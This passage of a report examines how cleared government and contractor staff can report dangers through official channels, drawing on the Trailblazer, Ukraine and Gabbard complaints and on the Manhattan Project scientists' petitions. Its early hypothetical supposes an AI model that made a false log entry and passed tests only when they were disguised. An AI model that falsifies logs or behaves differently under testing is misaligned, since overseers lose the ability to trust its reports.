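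The urgent concern procedure also requires the NSA researcher to connect the complaint to an intelligence activity. The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) applied this requirement to a complaint about the President's telephone call with a foreign leader and concluded that the complaint did not qualify. Reading sensor reports for signs of attack should count as an intelligence activity, but a warning about the future of advanced AI probably would not meet the requirement. If the agency had told Congress that the model passed all its tests but had not mentioned the disguised tests, the researcher could instead report a false statement or a wilful withholding of information, which are separate kinds of urgent concern.

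The Energy Department's special program for classified disclosures does not cover dangers to public health or safety. To warn of such a danger through the program, a researcher doing defence work at a national laboratory would have to argue that a manager's decision was gross mismanagement, which is difficult if reasonable people could defend the decision. A researcher employed by a contractor may also be able to rely on the general law for civilian agency contractors, which does cover such dangers.

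A **commercial lab employee** on a classified Defense Department contract can use the department's contractor law, which also protects disclosures about a substantial and specific danger. The law doesn't expressly exclude policy decisions, and a company manager's wish to meet a delivery date would be hard to call government policy. A court would probably still apply the *Chambers* factors, so the claim about missed attacks would again be more likely to be protected than the claim about loss of control. If the contract were with the NSA, section 3234 would apply instead.

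### If the manager broke a written test rule

In a version of this case with one fact changed, a written agency rule forbids testers from approving any model that has made a false log entry until a second team has investigated. The manager knows about the rule and orders the researcher to sign anyway.

The Defense Department civilian no longer needs to prove any danger, or how likely or soon the harm is, because the report reveals a breach of a rule. The researcher can report before signing, because an imminent violation is enough. The manager can no longer argue that skipping the investigation is a policy decision, because the manager has no lawful discretion to skip it. The Act now also protects a refusal to sign, because signing would itself break the rule.

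The wording of the rule matters a lot. Standley also argued that his supervisor's plan was illegal because a statute required the country to maintain its ability to detect nuclear explosions from space. But the statute placed that duty on the Secretary of Defense and did not prescribe any particular device. A rule requiring programs to "ensure adequate testing" would leave the researcher with much the same problem.

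Section 3234 would protect the NSA employee for reporting the breach, but still not for refusing to sign. The definition of an urgent concern mentions violations of law and executive orders, but not of agency rules. The researcher would therefore still need to show a serious problem or deficiency, though the inspector general would find it harder to dismiss the complaint as a difference of opinion.

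The laboratory employee could now report illegality under the Energy Department's program if the rule has legal force. A binding federal regulation would qualify, but a laboratory's internal manual might not.

The commercial lab employee must show a violation related to the government contract. That should be easy if the contract requires the company to follow the rule. If the rule appears only in the company's own safety policy, breaking it is probably not a violation of law, and the employee would have to prove a substantial and specific danger instead.

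## Have official channels worked for the people who used them?

Most complaints from cleared staff stay secret, including those that agencies handle well, so the public evidence consists of partial statistics and a few well-documented cases. Many of those cases became known because something went wrong.

### The Trailblazer complaint

Around 2000 the NSA had to choose between two ways of sorting the communications it intercepts. Its own staff had built a cheap program called ThinThread, but its leaders preferred Trailblazer, a much larger system that contractors would develop. In September 2002 three recently retired NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that Trailblazer was wasting public money. Diane Roark, a former staff member of the House intelligence committee, joined them. Thomas Drake, a senior executive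 still at the NSA, gave the investigators evidence.

The inspector general finished a classified report in December 2004. The government released a heavily redacted version in 2011, which shows that the investigators agreed with much of the complaint. They found that the NSA was spending inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the data available. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than a billion dollars. Outsiders cannot tell how much the complaint influenced that decision.

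By then Drake had also given a *Baltimore Sun* reporter information that he maintained was unclassified. In 2007 FBI agents investigating a different leak, about warrantless surveillance, searched the homes of Drake and all four complainants. Prosecutors never charged the four, but in 2010 they charged Drake with ten felonies, five of them under section 793(e) for keeping national defence information. Days before the trial in June 2011, prosecutors dropped every felony, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service, and criticised the government for taking so long.

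Drake had also gone to the press, so his prosecution is not clear evidence that he was punished for reporting officially. The searches of the other four homes are more troubling, because the people who lived there may have become suspects by using the official channel. John Crane, then a senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had given the complainants' names to the leak investigators and had destroyed records that might have helped Drake's defence.

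### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee sent a complaint to Michael Atkinson, then the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. White House officials had told the employee that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a July 25 phone call to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Atkinson saw signs of "an arguable political bias" in the complainant but found the complaint credible. He sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on August 26, the last day the law allowed.

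Maguire had a week to forward the complaint to the intelligence committees. His office asked the Justice Department whether he had to, and on September 3 the department concluded that he did not, because the call was not an intelligence activity. Its lawyers said the allegation of a crime should go to the department's Criminal Division. The complaint also mentioned Attorney General William Barr, who ran the department.

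The council that represents federal inspectors general protested that the Justice Department's opinion could have a "chilling effect" on future whistleblowers, according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019). The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2019), which wrote the opinion, replied that the Director might have an interest in foreign election interference, but insisted that this was not enough. This reading of the statute is defensible, but it let the executive branch decide whether Congress would see a complaint about the President.

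Atkinson told the House committee on September 9 that a complaint existed. Under growing public pressure, the administration gave it to the committees on September 25, more than three weeks late and 44 days after the employee had filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed Atkinson that April. Congress later let the inspector general alone decide what counts as an urgent concern, which closed the gap the Justice Department had relied on.

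The dispute resumed in 2026, when ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* accused Atkinson of turning the whistleblower process into a political weapon. According to the release, he interviewed only four people, none of whom had first-hand knowledge of the call, and never asked for the transcript. The complainant had also failed to tell investigators about earlier contact with Democratic committee staff.

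These criticisms of the inquiry are reasonable, but Atkinson had only 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, not whether it was true. The White House's record of the call, published that September, confirmed that Trump had asked for an investigation involving Biden.

ODNI also sent the Justice Department a criminal referral about "one or more former employees" and their role in the impeachment, according to the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas report in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment* that the referral sought investigations of both the complaint and its handling. Sen. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called the referral apparent retaliation in his office's *Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal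 Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* (2026). A referral only requests an investigation, but this one came almost seven years after the complaint.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In May 2025 someone complained to the same inspector general's office about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. Newsday reports that the complaint included an allegation that she had withheld access to classified information for political reasons, and that the inspector general at the time found this allegation did not appear credible.

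A complainant in that position can still go to the intelligence committees, but must first get instructions from the Director. The law makes no exception for complaints about the Director, so Gabbard's accuser needed instructions from Gabbard.

The complaint reached Congress on February 2, 2026, when the inspector general made it available to the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees). *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, gives the delay as more than nine months, but the dates it lists are between eight and nine months apart.

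In *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, Klepper (2026) reports that the complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard of withholding the complaint on the pretext of a legal review. Gabbard called the charge that she had hidden it "a blatant lie". She said she had never possessed the complaint and had first seen it about two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to give security guidance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. According to the inspector general's letter to Congress, she claimed her acting general counsel had never told her that guidance was outstanding. Even on Gabbard's account, the process stalled for months because her office failed to carry out a legal duty.

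The lawmakers could read a heavily redacted copy of the complaint but had to return it. When they asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted version, citing executive privilege, the President's right to keep some communications confidential. Warner and Representative Jim Himes called this unprecedented. They wrote on February 24 that the complainant still had no guidance on how to meet with the committees.

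The official channels in both the Ukraine case and this one would have been too slow for a researcher with three weeks to stop an AI model from entering service.

### When a report led to a correction

People inside the CIA's interrogation program, one of the government's most closely held, reported their concerns without leaking them, and an investigation helped to interrupt the harshest methods. In January 2003 the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, learned that some officers feared the treatment of prisoners at a secret overseas site might violate human rights. His staff investigated the program for more than a year and issued a highly critical classified report in May 2004. In June the CIA's director, George Tenet, suspended the harshest methods. The agency later resumed some of them with new legal approval, and a redacted version of the report with most of its findings did not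 become public until 2009.

Franz Gayl's case is closer to a warning about unsafe equipment. Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, told congressional staff in 2007 that the Corps had neglected an urgent request from Iraq for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2008 that officials had mishandled the request. By then, Defense Secretary Robert Gates had made the vehicles a priority, and officials later credited them with saving many lives. The Marine Corps suspended Gayl's clearance in 2010. He returned to work in 2011 after the Office of Special Counsel intervened.

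In 2016 a panel of inspectors general from other agencies found that George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, had retaliated against an NSA whistleblower. Ellard contested the finding. Agencies argue that staff don't need to leak because inspectors general will listen, and in 2014 Ellard had said that Edward Snowden could have come to him.

### Losing a clearance

An agency can revoke a person's clearance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did to J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954, and then dismiss them because they can no longer do the job.

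The leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), did not involve a whistleblower. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for the denial. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance. Granting one requires predicting how a person will behave, and he thought an outside board lacked the expertise to second-guess that prediction. The Board could check only matters such as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures.

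If an agency revokes an engineer's clearance a week after the engineer reports a dangerous AI model, *Egan* bars the engineer from asking the Board to decide whether the stated security concern was a pretext. But the ruling applies only unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise", and Congress has since provided a limited remedy.

President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. According to the inspectors general's guide *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, the directive covers contractors' employees as well as officials, but does not protect disclosures to the press. An employee complains first to the agency's inspector general and can then ask a panel of three inspectors general, like the one that judged Ellard, to review the case. The panel can recommend a remedy,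 but the agency head decides whether to follow it.

Congress wrote a similar ban into law in 2014, in section 3341(j) of title 50 of the U.S. Code. An employee can appeal within the executive branch and may receive back pay and up to $300,000 in damages. The statute does not give the employee a right to sue over the merits of the clearance decision.

### How often complainants win

The best recent figures come from GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024), in which the Government Accountability Office examined retaliation complaints by FBI staff. Its figures cover complaints that reached the Justice Department's adjudication and appeals offices:

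| | 2009–2013 | 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints closed | 16 | 50 |
| Failed to meet the basic legal requirements | 9 | 24 |
| Settled | 0 | 8 |
| Department ordered a remedy | 3 | 4 |

In the later period, at most 12 of the 50 complainants won a settlement or a remedy. GAO did not judge the complaints again, so it is unclear how many of the others had good cases. The process was slow even for those who won. The two offices closed fewer than half of the complaints within a year, and one complaint lasted about six and a half years.

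The earlier, investigative stage of the Justice Department's process has improved. Between 2009 and 2013, investigators rejected half of the complaints GAO reviewed at least partly because the employee had reported the original problem to the wrong person, often a supervisor. Congress changed the law in 2016 to protect reports to supervisors, and the share rejected for this reason fell to about 4%.

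Most of the retaliation complaints concerned dismissals, transfers and similar decisions. GAO found only four FBI complaints of retaliation through security clearances from 2018 through 2023. That count may understate the problem, because the FBI's mandatory training did not mention that the inspector general could review such cases.

An older figure for the intelligence agencies is much worse. In 2018 the *Daily Beast* reported on an unpublished review of 190 alleged reprisals at six agencies. The agencies had ruled for the whistleblower in only one case. Outsiders can't judge how many of the claims had merit without seeing the review.

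### Revocations for political reasons

Most of the prominent clearance revocations since January 2025 have involved people who were not known for making protected disclosures. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a group that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Liz Cheney (ACLU of D.C., *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, 2026). That August he revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials. Some had worked on matters that angered him, such as the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election (Riccardi and Toropin, *Former Air Force secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*, 2026).

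The revocation of Frank Kendall's clearance also differs from retaliation for an authorised report. On August 7, 2026 the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Kendall, who was Secretary of the Air Force under Biden, alleging that he had disclosed classified information about the capabilities of Air Force One to the media, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*. The dispute concerns a jet that Qatar gave Trump. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified and announced on August 10 that he would sue. A week later, Stassis (2026), in *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*, reported that he would sue alongside others who had lost clearances since Trump took office. Kendall either leaked, if the Pentagon is right, or was punished for public criticism, if he is right, but he did not use a protected channel in either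 case.

Mark Zaid's case is more closely connected to whistleblowing. Zaid, Kendall's lawyer, had helped represent the Ukraine complainant, and Trump's March 2025 order named him too. He sued, and in December Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore his access. Ali called the revocation "retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025). Ali's order still allowed agencies to revoke the clearance for independent reasons through their normal procedures.

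The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026) reports that the Justice Department appealed, arguing that courts may not second-guess who gets access to secrets. The Knight Institute, which supports Zaid, lists the appeal as argued on May 14, 2026, and awaiting a decision. If Zaid wins, whistleblowers who lost a clearance would have a better argument that a court may examine the government's motive. If he loses, whistleblowers may also have more trouble finding an experienced lawyer with the clearance to discuss the facts.

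### The removal of inspectors general

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) puts the total at nearly 20 by June 2026. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but declined to reinstate the officials who had sued. The administration also paused funding for the inspectors general's council, which temporarily took some inspectors general's websites offline.

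Civil servants' other channels were also weakened. Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, and the removal of a member left the Merit Systems Protection Board with too few members to decide appeals for several months in 2025. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) concludes that the government is getting less oversight, citing the dismissals, cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

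Trump nominated Platte Moring to replace Storch. Christopher Fox, who became Inspector General of the Intelligence Community in October 2025, sent the Gabbard complaint to Congress. Newsday reports that Fox would not have called the complaint urgent but respected his predecessor's decision. That is some evidence that a new appointee will still forward an unwelcome complaint. But Fox, his colleagues and an engineer deciding whether to trust them all know what happened to Atkinson.

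### How common is retaliation?

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Intelligence was the most common industry, with a fifth of the cases. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects missing information. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half, though it helped at least 17%.

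Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is small and includes only famous, successful disclosures. It would leave out an employee whose manager quietly fixed the problem, or one who gave up after a threat. An engineer therefore can't use the figures to estimate how likely retaliation is.

Their finding about where people report is more reliable, because an independent study found the same pattern. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. People tend to go further outside when the first person they tell does nothing. An engineer with a security clearance can lawfully go only as far as an inspector general or Congress, and the next person to tell after that is usually a reporter.

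## What became of the atomic scientists' wartime petitions?

In 1944 and 1945, some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build the atomic bomb, tried to influence what their government would do with it. No inspector general covered the project, and no law protected scientists who complained. The scientists could approach a political leader privately, if they knew one, or give their superiors a message and hope that the army, which ran the project, would pass it on.

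### Bohr's meetings and Rotblat's departure

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had escaped from German occupation in 1943 and advised the project, appealed directly to Winston Churchill and President Roosevelt. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb after the war. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell Stalin about the project early, without technical details, so that the three countries could agree on controls before an arms race began. Churchill was hostile when they met in May 1944. Roosevelt was friendly in August, but in September he and Churchill signed a secret note that rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. They also called for inquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to prevent him from leaking information, particularly to the Russians.

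Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany was not building one, he left. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he discussed his objections. He therefore told people he was leaving to rejoin his family in Europe. His colleagues could not consider his real reason, although the news about Germany bore on their work too. Rotblat campaigned against nuclear weapons after the war and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

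### The Franck Report

Organised dissent came mainly from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor. By 1945 its main work was finished, so its scientists had more time for second thoughts, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011).

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up an Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on postwar policy. Four physicists served as its Scientific Panel: Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* describes a meeting on May 31 at which Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Others objected that the bomb might fail, or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into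 the demonstration area. The committee recommended bombing a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson told President Truman of the recommendation on June 6.

After Compton briefed the Chicago scientists on June 2, seven of them wrote their own assessment. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Germany, chaired the group, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which everyone else was unaware.

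The committee first argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had uranium. A bigger American stockpile would not bring safety either, because an enemy who feared falling behind might strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few cities. The committee predicted that an arms race would start no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb, and that other countries might take three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

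Franck and his colleagues thought only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, the countries allied against Germany and Japan. The United States might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if those countries and the American public approved. Less famously, the committee also argued that if an agreement was unlikely, even a demonstration would be a mistake, because it would start the race sooner. In that case, the United States would do better to keep its work secret and extend its lead.

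Compton forwarded the report to Stimson's office on June 12 and warned in an accompanying letter that delay could prolong the war and cause more deaths. Stimson asked the Scientific Panel for its view. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied on June 16, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and they disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems.

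Yoshida and von Hippel (2016) point out in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* that this reply largely answered a different question. Franck wanted a demonstration for the allies, to make arms control possible, but the panel judged it as a way to make Japan surrender. The panel mentioned the worry about later negotiations but sided with colleagues who thought immediate use would improve international prospects. It also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. The Interim Committee confirmed its own original recommendation on June 21.

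The panel may have been less united than its reply suggested. Three days after Hiroshima, the physicist Karl Darrow recorded that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and that the four men had argued for about an hour. Lawrence wrote back that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes.

### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and a member of Franck's committee, had helped start the project by drafting Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt. In early 1945 he tried to arrange a meeting with Roosevelt, using a letter of introduction from Einstein, but the President died in April. The White House sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes listened to him in May but disagreed, partly because he thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

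Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman. In his first draft, dated July 3, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked the President not to use them "in the present phase of the war". The draft gained 59 signatures in Chicago, according to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*.

Szilard sent the draft to colleagues at other sites with a letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), explaining why they should sign even if the petition changed nothing. He reminded them that people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against their government's crimes, although those Germans would have risked their lives by protesting. The scientists, he wrote, risked only "the displeasure" of the people running the project.

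Szilard softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed, including Szilard. Published counts vary because the signatures were spread over nine copies.

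Scientists at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, wrote two versions of Szilard's petition. Eighteen people endorsed most of his first draft but replaced its ending with a call to warn Japan about the new weapon. At least 67 signed another version, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb and give Japan time to consider. One of them was Howard Gest, a young chemist who later searched the archives for the petition (Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*). Together, the three petitions had about 155 signatures.

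Two other Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition. They accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and claimed to speak for people with children fighting in the Pacific. In a separate letter, Parker argued that using the bomb would help the United States "tame" the Soviet Union. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition. Kirstein attributes this to Oppenheimer's belief that scientists should not try to influence decisions about using the bomb, although Oppenheimer was himself advising on its use.

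### The Chicago poll

Compton also had his staff polled. Section chiefs showed their groups five options, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest with fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
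| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

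Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a senior officer on the project, added the first two figures and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. One could equally add the second and third and conclude that 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. Both readings are possible because the most popular option, "a military demonstration in Japan", could mean bombing a remote base or a city. Hardly anyone wanted to keep the bomb secret and out of the war, but fewer than one in six chose the option closest to the government's plan.

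### How the petition failed to reach Truman

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. The petition then travelled as follows:

1. On July 19 Szilard gave it to Compton. He put the signed copy in a sealed envelope, to be opened only by someone authorised to open the President's mail.
2. On July 24 Compton sent Nichols his comments on it.
3. On July 25 Nichols wrote to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, enclosing the petitions from both sites.
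4. On August 1, after keeping the papers for about a week, Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's office in the War Department.
5. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put them in a secret file.

Truman never saw the petition, and the army dropped the first bomb on August 6. Nichols had recommended sending the papers to the President "with the proper comments", mainly because he thought this would help to "control the individual activities of the various scientists".

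R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded the War Department's reasons in 1946: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and Truman was abroad. The last reason is weak because Truman could still receive secret documents at the Potsdam Conference in Germany. On July 18, Groves wrote a report on the first bomb test, and a courier got it to Potsdam by July 21, according to the documents Wellerstein collected in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. The army finalised the order to bomb Japan on July 25, the day Nichols wrote to Groves.

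### What the army did afterwards

Groves had distrusted Szilard for years. In 1942 he drafted a letter asking for Szilard's internment as an enemy alien, but Stimson refused to send it. Mitchell (2025) reports in *On July 4, 1945* that the FBI was already following Szilard by July 1945, when Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser for help against him.

After the war, officials compiled lists that marked each Chicago signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that the army used the lists to retaliate against signers, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. The lists do show that scientists came under scrutiny for signing a lawful petition sent through official channels.

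In August 1945 Szilard told the army he intended to make the petition public. Groves's office wanted it marked Secret again, and Szilard asked for a written explanation. He received a three-page letter that was also stamped Secret. The officer who wrote it supposed that people reading the petition might otherwise conclude that dissension had slowed the project. The petition stayed classified until 1958, as Gest recounts. Classifying a document for that reason today would probably violate the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

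The army released the Franck Report sooner, but censored it. Rabinowitch asked for its declassification in January 1946, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine he had co-founded, published it that May. Wellerstein (2012) compared the versions in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. Some cuts concerned technical matters, such as the use of thorium. Others were purely political, such as the removal of a statement that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an international agreement. The censors inked over one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until he saw the original in 2014. In it, the committee feared that other nations might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein was unsure of the word "nascent".

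### Why the dissent failed

Kirstein argues that historians have exaggerated the dissent, because neither Franck nor Szilard opposed using the bomb in all circumstances. The final petition did not ask for a demonstration. The Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration on July 26, and Japan did not accept them, so the government could claim to have loosely met Szilard's first condition. The declaration did not mention the new weapon or whether the emperor could stay. Kirstein's correction is useful, but he places Szilard too close to Truman's policy. Franck wanted other nations to approve before any attack, and most of the Oak Ridge signers wanted a demonstration, but the government planned neither.

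Acting late hurt the scientists' case. The Interim Committee had already made its recommendation when Franck's group wrote its report, and the petition reached Stimson's office five days before Hiroshima. But Bohr had begun his appeals more than a year earlier, and he failed too. An earlier petition might have led to a longer discussion, though there is little reason to think it would have changed the result.

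Secrecy made it hard for the dissenters to find allies or test their arguments. The army cut off telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, and the eighteen Oak Ridge signers had not seen the Franck Report. Congress and the public could not take part in the debate. The scientists also knew little about Japan's military position or its debates over surrender, and Oppenheimer later admitted that the Scientific Panel didn't either. Even with better information, the scientists would probably have disagreed with one another, as the poll suggests. Nichols used their disagreement to argue that they broadly supported the army's plans.

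The best explanation is that leaders had heard the main arguments and rejected them. Bohr had met Roosevelt and Churchill, and Szilard had met Byrnes. The Interim Committee had discussed a demonstration. It had also already heard Franck's point that the American monopoly would be short, because industrialists had told it that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind. One of its members, Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, came to favour giving Japan a few days' warning of the attack. He left his post on July 1 and got a meeting with Truman, where he argued that an invasion would be unnecessary. Clark Clifford, later a Truman adviser, recalled Truman saying that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Clifford published this in 1991, so it is weaker evidence than a record from 1945.

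Historians differ over why leaders rejected the scientists' arguments. Gar Alperovitz, whose work Gest summarises, holds that leaders used the bomb to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. If so, Franck's warning about Soviet distrust was unlikely to persuade them. Barton Bernstein puts more weight on the project's momentum and on assumptions that no leader was ready to question. Gest accepts Bernstein's view but still regrets that officials kept the petition from Truman.

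The petition might have mattered by correcting what Truman believed about the target. On July 25 he wrote in his diary that it would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Unlike most scholars, Wellerstein thinks Truman sincerely believed this. If Wellerstein is right, the President misunderstood a basic fact that many of his scientists knew. In his first draft, Szilard bluntly called the bomb a means of annihilating cities. The final version discussed danger to cities mainly as a threat to the United States after the war, so the changes that won Szilard more signatures may have removed the sentence Truman most needed to read.

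It is also unclear whether a demonstration would have worked. Yoshida and von Hippel calculate that the flash from a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak in about eight seconds, and that few officials would have seen it. A bomb dropped on a forest near Tokyo would have left visible damage about three kilometres across and might have impressed the government as much as the destruction of two distant cities did. They doubt that any demonstration would have prevented an arms race with Stalin.

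### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly about the bomb's existence and its political consequences, though many technical details remained secret. Their next dispute with the army was over peacetime control of atomic energy. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had begun drafting a law before the war ended, and the notes of the Interim Committee (1945) record both men as present at its meeting on July 19. In October Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the resulting bill. It would have given a part-time commission sweeping powers over nuclear research, allowed serving officers to hold its top posts, and punished breaches of its security rules with up to ten years in prison.

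May's committee planned to hold one day of hearings. After scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos protested to newspapers and members of Congress, it held a second, at which Szilard testified against the bill. The scientists were again divided, with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supporting the bill. But the opponents no longer needed their superiors to carry their message. They set up offices in Washington and formed a national federation, now the Federation of American Scientists. According to a summary of *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), they told the public that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb and that there was no effective defence against it. Franck's committee had made much the same case in secret. Rabinowitch wanted its report released partly to support this campaign, by showing that scientists had foreseen the political problems before the army used the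 bomb.

The May-Johnson bill stalled, and Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission. The scientists deserve much of the credit, but they also had help from White House officials, who disliked how little control the first bill gave the President. Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, exactly a year after the petition reached the War Department, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army in January 1947.

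The scientists did not get everything they wanted. Negotiations on international control, the main aim of the Franck Report, failed. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada alarmed Congress while it was considering McMahon's bill, and members added much stricter secrecy rules and a committee to represent the military. The final Act created the category of Restricted Data and allowed the death penalty for people who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States.

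## What happened to later dissenters in nuclear weapons programs?

The wartime Scientific Panel was temporary, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a permanent General Advisory Committee of outside experts to advise the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). J. Robert Oppenheimer became the committee's first chairman. In October 1949, weeks after the first Soviet atomic test became public, the AEC asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

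### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", uses an ordinary atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that deuterium was cheap and that designers could keep adding more, so the bomb's power was limited only by the need to deliver it. The committee expected the explosion to be hundreds of times larger than those of existing bombs. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but warned that only a full-scale test could show whether a design worked.

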